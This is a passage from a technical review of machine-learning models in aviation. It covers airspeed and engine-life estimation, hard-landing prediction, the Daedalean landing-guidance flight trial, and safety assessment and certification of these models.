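where a is the measured forward acceleration, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the pitch angle. This is true for any aircraft at any speed, so the method needs no training data. But small errors accumulate. A pitch error of 0.1 degrees adds about 1 m/s to the estimated change in airspeed every minute, or 10 m/s in ten minutes. The filter therefore needs other measurements to correct it, and it takes some of them from the pitot tube and the vanes. Ice could affect all of these sensors together. The researchers tested the method on blocked pressure ports in a Cessna Citation simulator.

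A drone can estimate its airspeed more simply, from the power its propeller needs at a given rotation rate. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) presents a formula for this, which the drone calibrates in flight using its satellite-measured velocity. The formula requires no earlier airspeed data, but ice on the blades would presumably make the calibration inaccurate.

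Developers can also fill gaps in the data, ideally with test flights. Brandl and Battipede (2021) divided simulated data by manoeuvre and used cross-validation to find which manoeuvres produce a better estimator of the airflow angles. Developers can then fly only those manoeuvres, which costs much less than flying them all. In *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System*, Sahu and colleagues (2026) instead filled the gaps in their flight-test data with simulated data. They then checked the network against further real flights, but these can't confirm its accuracy in parts of the envelope where nobody has flown.

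### Predicting remaining engine life

An engine's remaining life is known only once the engine has failed, and airlines try to remove engines before then. If half of a fleet's engines would fail after 6,000 flights and half after 12,000, the true average life is 9,000 flights. But if the airline removes every surviving engine at 10,000 flights, a developer who leaves out the removed engines would estimate an average of 6,000, and one who counts each removal as a failure would estimate 8,000.

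The correct approach uses a removed engine as evidence that its life was longer than the time it served. If f(t) is the probability that the model gives to a failure after t flights, and S(c) the probability of lasting longer than c flights, training maximises

Σ log f(tᵢ) over failed engines + Σ log S(cⱼ) over removed engines

Even this can't show whether the survivors would have lasted 11,000 flights or 20,000, because the airline never let one fly past 10,000.

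Researchers mostly avoid the problem by using engines that NASA simulated until they failed. The older collection, C-MAPSS, has four parts. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025) lists their sizes:

| Part | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
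| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 |

New work still relies on the easier parts of the dataset. *A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (Hossain, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) combined four networks and evaluated them only on FD001 and FD003. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) reports a root mean square error (RMSE) of 13.28 flights on FD001. Both parts cover a single flight condition, so they can't show whether a model can tell wear from a change in conditions. Suppose wear raises an engine temperature by 30 degrees over the engine's life, and a change of altitude and throttle raises it by 100. A model trained in one condition could mistake a healthy engine in another condition for a worn-out one.

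Scores also depend on how researchers define the label. Many assume that a healthy engine shows no sign of its age, so they keep the label constant until deterioration begins and count down from there. If the constant is 125 flights, a prediction of 125 for an engine with 200 flights left counts as having no error. *A deep learning-based prognostic approach for predicting turbofan engine degradation* cites errors as low as 7.78 for a study that introduced its own rule for when deterioration starts, and 12.19 for another on FD001. Part of that difference may come from the labels.

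NASA's scoring rule penalizes overestimates of an engine's remaining life more than underestimates, because an overestimate can lead to a failure in service, while an underestimate wastes some of the remaining life. For each engine, the rule adds a penalty of exp(d/10) − 1 for an overestimate of d flights and exp(d/13) − 1 for an underestimate of d flights. An error of 20 flights therefore adds 6.4 points if it is an overestimate and 3.7 if it is an underestimate.

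The newer collection, N-CMAPSS, simulates whole flights with climb, cruise and descent. According to *A stacked deep convolutional neural network to predict the remaining useful life* (2021), the version prepared for a 2021 competition contains 90 simulated histories with seven failure modes, grouped into flights of one to three hours, three to five hours, and more than five hours. A developer could train on the two shorter classes and test on the longest, which would show how well a model transfers to an airline with different routes. In *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines*, Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) trained a model to predict which component will fail and when. Its RMSE was 38% lower than that of earlier work on the same test split, but this result doesn't show how the model would perform on real engines or on a failure mode missing from training.

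The number of engines limits what any of these results can prove. In the three N-CMAPSS subsets that the 2025 review describes, the test sets contain four, three and six engines. A model with acceptable predictions for all six engines could still fail on up to 39% of similar engines, even if each of the six supplied many thousands of sensor readings. The same question about what the labels represent applies to the bearing-life network in the ForMuLA project, and a formal proof of the network's stability doesn't resolve it.

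### Predicting hard landings and unstable approaches

Labels for landings can come from the recorded flight data. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) uses data from A320s and labels a landing as hard if the vertical acceleration exceeds a limit, which differs between aircraft types. *Bayesian deep learning for aircraft hard landing safety assessment* instead defines a hard landing by vertical speed at touchdown, so the same landing could get different labels under the two definitions.

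A limit also gives opposite labels to almost identical cases. If it is 1.80 g, a landing at 1.79 g falls below it and one at 1.81 g exceeds it, although the difference may be smaller than the sensor's error. But very different flying can get the same label. *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares a pilot who descends steadily at 700 feet per minute with one who varies between 400 and 1,000. Neither triggers an alarm, so a model trained on alarms would learn to treat the two approaches as equally good.

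Predicting the measured value avoids both problems, because every landing then provides information and an airline can apply its own limit afterwards. The vertical-speed study does this and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

Labels for unstable approaches also need a rule about how long the deviation lasts. *Explaining Aviation Safety Incidents Using Deep Temporal Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) labels an approach as too fast only if the excess speed persists for one nautical mile on either side of the point where the aircraft passes 1,000 feet. This excludes gusts and sensor noise. A go-around label records the crew's decision to abandon the landing, although a go-around looks like a clearer event than an unstable approach. *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024) notes that airlines and pilots differ in when they go around. A model trained on one airline's flights therefore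 partly learns that airline's habits.

*E-Pilots* (2022) presents a hard-landing predictor intended to help crews decide whether to go around. On data from 58,177 flights, it detected 85% of hard landings and correctly identified 74% of normal ones at the point where the crew has to decide. If 1% of landings were hard, then in 10,000 approaches the system would give 85 correct warnings, miss 15 hard landings and give 2,574 false warnings. Crews who followed every warning would abandon more than a quarter of their approaches, and go-arounds also carry risks.

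Predicting a hard landing closer to touchdown would probably be more accurate but less useful. The A320 study uses data from the last 30 seconds up to touchdown, which is suitable for explaining a hard landing afterwards but is complete too late to prevent one.

Testing on a later year shows whether a model still works after traffic and procedures change. *On the Statistics and Predictability of Go-Arounds* (2011) describes a simple classifier trained on data from 2006 to 2008 and tested on data from 2009. In the training years, with alerts active 15% of the time, a go-around was nine times as likely during an alert as at other times. (The paper reports that the alerts captured 39% of go-arounds, but a ratio of nine implies that they captured about 61% and missed 39%.) The classifier did worse on the 2009 data.

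### Adapting a model to another fleet

An airline that introduces a new aircraft type has few recordings of it. *Transfer Learning with Large-Scale Quantile Regression* (2022) tries to compensate by using recordings of other types. It predicts high values of the vertical acceleration at touchdown, using more than 630,000 flights by Boeing 737s and A320s and about 10,000 by A380s. The method uses measured accelerations, so it can be applied to a new fleet before that fleet has recorded many hard landings.

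Adapting an engine-life model is harder, because a new fleet may not have had any failures. *Aero-Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Bi-Discrepancy Network* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with two outputs that each estimate the remaining life. The method first finds the records from the new fleet on which the two estimates differ most, since these are probably the least like the old fleet's data. It then adjusts the network's internal features until they are similar for both fleets. This requires neither a physical model of the engine nor a flight-test campaign.

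But making two fleets look alike can remove a real difference between them. Suppose half of the old fleet's records come from worn engines, compared with a tenth of the new fleet's. To match the overall distributions, the network would have to give the features of worn engines to 40% of the new fleet's records, all from healthy engines. The airline would then remove good engines early. If the new fleet were more worn than the old one, worn engines would look healthy. The two outputs could agree in both cases, so the developer needs direct measurements by mechanics of the condition of at least a few engines from the new fleet.

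## Flight trials and the decision to deploy

Even a well-tested model may behave differently on a real approach with its own camera and computer. Developers usually check this first in shadow mode, in which the model runs during the flight but can't influence it. The pilot flies as usual while a recorder stores the camera images, the model's outputs and a separate measurement of the aircraft's position. After landing, engineers compare the outputs with the measured position.

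### Planning a trial

The reference has to be more accurate than the model. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations σ_m for the model and σ_r for the reference, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(σ_m² + σ_r²)

A model with a typical error of 5 m will seem to have an error of 11.2 m if the reference's typical error is 10 m, but only 5.1 m if the reference's typical error is 1 m.

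Shadow mode doesn't show where the aircraft would go if the model steered it, because the pilot keeps correcting the flight path. It also doesn't show how a pilot would respond to the guidance. Later trials can test both, first by showing the guidance to a pilot who can see the runway, then by letting the autopilot follow it while a pilot stands ready to take over.

Engineers can use gaps in the data to help decide where to fly. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a joint project between Daedalean and the FAA. When each position parameter was divided into ten intervals, the project's training and validation data filled about 700 of the 1,000 resulting cells. Most of the empty cells represented conditions that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent far to one side of the centreline. The data also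 lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 m, and contained too little bad weather. A trial aimed at these gaps would include flights to a wide desert runway and flights on some hazy days. Data for the most dangerous positions near the ground would have to come from a simulator.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

The project's trial took place on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board to observe. A pilot flew a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing, and a tablet in the cabin displayed the system's guidance. The researchers evaluated the stretch from about 3.7 km to 560 m before the runway, using GPS as the reference. The two flights included 18 approaches and two final landings:

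| Runway | Approaches there in the training data | Trial approaches | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Clear afternoon | Guidance on all four, with brief losses in hard turns on two |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Clear afternoon | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing | Clear afternoon | Good guidance on an 8-degree descent |
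| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Low sun, severe glare | Guidance on all three, but distance and height slightly too low |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Around and after sunset | Guidance from 2.6 km at first, then from shorter distances as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing | Low light, outside the ODD | No guidance |

(The project report's appendix numbers the approaches differently from its main text, which the table follows.)

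On the first approach, the guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way. The researchers assumed a GPS uncertainty of 10 m, which corresponds to almost 0.4 degrees vertically near the end of the evaluated stretch. GPS error alone could therefore explain a difference of that size.

At Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not identify the correct one, but it withheld guidance because its estimated uncertainty was high. The errors in distance and height came from a wrong runway width in the database. If the database lists a 32 m runway as 30 m wide, the calculated distance and height are about 6% too small, although the angles are still correct. Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The FAA pilots also noted that the system failed to detect the runway in evening light when they could still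 see it.

The appendix records a more serious failure, in which the system locked onto something outside the runway on two approaches of the second flight and gave wrong guidance. Its monitor for unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the current version easily detects this situation and gives no guidance, but new flights would have to confirm this.

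The researchers conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Their explanations are plausible, but the trial can't establish a failure rate. Two wrong results in 18 approaches are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 35%, and several approaches were deliberate stress tests. The trial also didn't fill most of the known data gaps, since none of the runways was wider than 46 m and all three airports were near the same coast.

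Published accounts of later trials contain fewer figures. Warwick, in *Leonardo Flight Tests Daedalean’s AI-Based Visual Awareness System*, reports that the system detected traffic at up to 2.5 nautical miles in tests with two helicopters. This maximum doesn't show how often the system missed aircraft within that range. AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025) describes a trial that went beyond shadow mode, in which Moog and Daedalean connected the visual system to the flight management system of a Bell OH-58 helicopter, which then navigated without GPS.

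### From error rates to the safety assessment

The harm from a wrong output depends on what the aircraft does with it. Safety engineers therefore list the ways in which a function can fail and grade each by its effect. Balduzzi and colleagues graded the same landing system for two uses:

| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
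| Loss of guidance, without a warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, with a warning | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, without a warning | Major | Catastrophic |
| Loss of the monitor | Major | Catastrophic |

In advisory use, a pilot flying in daylight and good weather is assumed to notice wrong guidance and correct the flight path. An autonomous aircraft without an independent check could fly into the ground. The guidance function therefore needs assurance level C for advice and level A for autonomous landing, which EASA won't accept at first.

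Engineers then trace each failure to its causes in a fault tree. The rates of alternative causes roughly add up. If two things have to go wrong together, the rates multiply, but the second has to be the rate that applies when the first has already happened:

P(undetected failure) = P(detector fails) · P(monitor misses it, given that the detector has failed)

Suppose a detector fails on one approach in 1,000 and a monitor catches 99% of those failures. One approach in 100,000 then has an undetected failure. If fog causes all the failures and also weakens the monitor so that it catches only half, the figure is one in 2,000. For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. The table assumes two-hour flights and treats every undetected failure as catastrophic:

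| Cause of detector failures | Undetected failures | Multiple of the target rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fog, monitor catches 99% | 1 in 100,000 approaches | 5,000 |
| Fog causes a tenth, monitor catches half of those and 99% of the rest | 1 in 17,000 approaches | 30,000 |
| Fog causes all, monitor catches half | 1 in 2,000 approaches | 250,000 |

In the middle row, fog causes a tenth of the detector's failures but about 85% of the undetected ones. Targets for the simplest small aircraft are more lenient, at about one in a million flight hours, but even the rate in the first row is five times that.

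Balduzzi and colleagues considered a detector that misses the runway in 10% of frames and loses its lock after ten misses in a row. Assuming six frames a second and independent misses, they estimated the chance of losing the lock at about one in six million over five minutes. If each miss were 90% likely to be followed by another, the detector would lose its lock about seven times in those five minutes at the same overall miss rate. They acknowledge that a complete assessment would have to include such correlations.

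A model that can't meet the target alone can still advise a pilot, or check a conventional landing aid and raise an alarm when the two disagree. It can also guide the aircraft for as long as an independent source, such as satellite navigation, agrees with it. Suppose this source, like the model, has an undetected error on one approach in 100,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on one approach in ten billion, which meets the target. But if 1% of the model's undetected errors have a cause that affects both, such as a wrong entry in a shared runway database, the combined rate is 50 times the target.

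### Choices when the evidence falls short

Gathering more data makes sense when developers know what is missing, as Daedalean did with wide runways, but it is less promising when the failures have no visible pattern.

Narrowing the operational design domain can make the function more reliable if failures are concentrated in a few conditions. Suppose low light makes up 5% of approaches but causes 80% of failures. Excluding it lowers the failure rate from one in 1,000 approaches to about one in 4,750. Crews then lose the function when they may want it most, and something has to switch it off reliably when the light fades. The developers also need to fly new test approaches to confirm the lower rate.

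An independent source is a good remedy for rare errors that another sensor would expose. Limiting the model to giving advice is appropriate if the pilot can see the right answer in time to act on it. The authority should refuse deployment if developers can't explain the failures, or if nobody could take over when the model fails. Based on the Florida results alone, the reasonable decision would be to run more trials with the missing monitor switched on.

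### Advisory use and the risk of reliance

The main argument for early advisory use is that pilots also miss traffic. In a small aircraft, a single pilot has to look for other aircraft while flying, navigating and using the radio. Suppose the pilot overlooks 20% of nearby aircraft and a camera system independently overlooks 40%. Together they overlook only 8%, so even a mediocre system helps. Early use would also provide recordings of conditions too rare for a trial to seek out. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods can't achieve.

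However, pilots may look outside less once they are used to the system. If the pilot then misses 60% of aircraft, the pilot and system together miss 24%, which is worse than the pilot alone before the system was introduced. With a system that misses 10%, they would together miss 6%, a clear improvement. Whether early use is safer therefore depends on how good the system is and how much the pilot's lookout deteriorates.

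Pilots' reliance on the system would also undermine the hazard grades. Wrong guidance without a warning is graded as major for the advisory use only because the pilot is expected to notice it. Good performance outside the ODD can increase that reliance. At Sebastian, the system still gave useful guidance after sunset, although its limits required the sun to be at least 5 degrees above the horizon. Pilots who had seen this might trust it in other unapproved conditions.

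EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It cites no measurements of how pilots' behaviour changes. A developer could measure this in a simulator by giving one group of pilots correct guidance on 50 approaches and wrong guidance on the next, and giving another group wrong guidance on their first approach. If far fewer pilots in the first group noticed the error, the developer could not count the pilot as a check in the safety assessment.

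### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so earlier test results may not apply to the new version. It might find 40 runways that the old version missed, but miss 15 that the old one found. The operational design domain (ODD), the requirements and correct labels can carry over, but the developer has to repeat the performance tests and any formal proofs, and recalculate monitor limits that depend on the network's internal features.

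Stored images reduce the amount of new flying needed to test a retrained model. The Florida aircraft recorded both images and outputs, so Daedalean could run a later version on the same approaches. But images that prompted the retraining are no longer independent evidence of the new model's performance. If the old model was steering the aircraft, the recordings also can't show where the new model would have taken it.

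According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also requires an impact analysis after any change to the platform that runs the model, such as new hardware, to decide which objectives the applicant must reassess. For a problem at a single airport, it may be cheaper to block that airport in the runway database until the next planned update. The US pilots' association AOPA reports that mechanics install updates to Daedalean's networks on the ground, and only after testing and validation.

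### Approvals by December 2026

There is no confirmed airworthiness approval of a learned flight function by December 2026, but there may have been one, because public information on that year's approvals is limited.

The most advanced publicly known candidate for certification is PilotEye, a traffic detector from Daedalean and Avidyne for general aviation aircraft. Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that Avidyne applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft type. Avidyne seeks level C certification from the FAA, with EASA validating the application in parallel. The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and in June 2025 AIN gave the end of that year,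 with two of four audits complete. In October 2025, AOPA reported that the review was still under way and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation.

The public evidence on PilotEye's performance consists mainly of its developers' claims. Aerospace Testing International reports that PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each would close that distance in about 26 seconds. Future Transport News' *Daedalean’s Visual Traffic Detection System in Work* (2021) reports Daedalean's claim that its traffic detection system tracked more than 95% of all intruders, but doesn't explain how the company measured this.

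The FAA has approved an Issue Paper at level D for the Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising levels. Collins supplied a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The Issue Paper records how such evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment. It is an agreement on the method of compliance, not approval to install the equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that being only one component of a larger program did not exempt the network from the usual assurance requirements.
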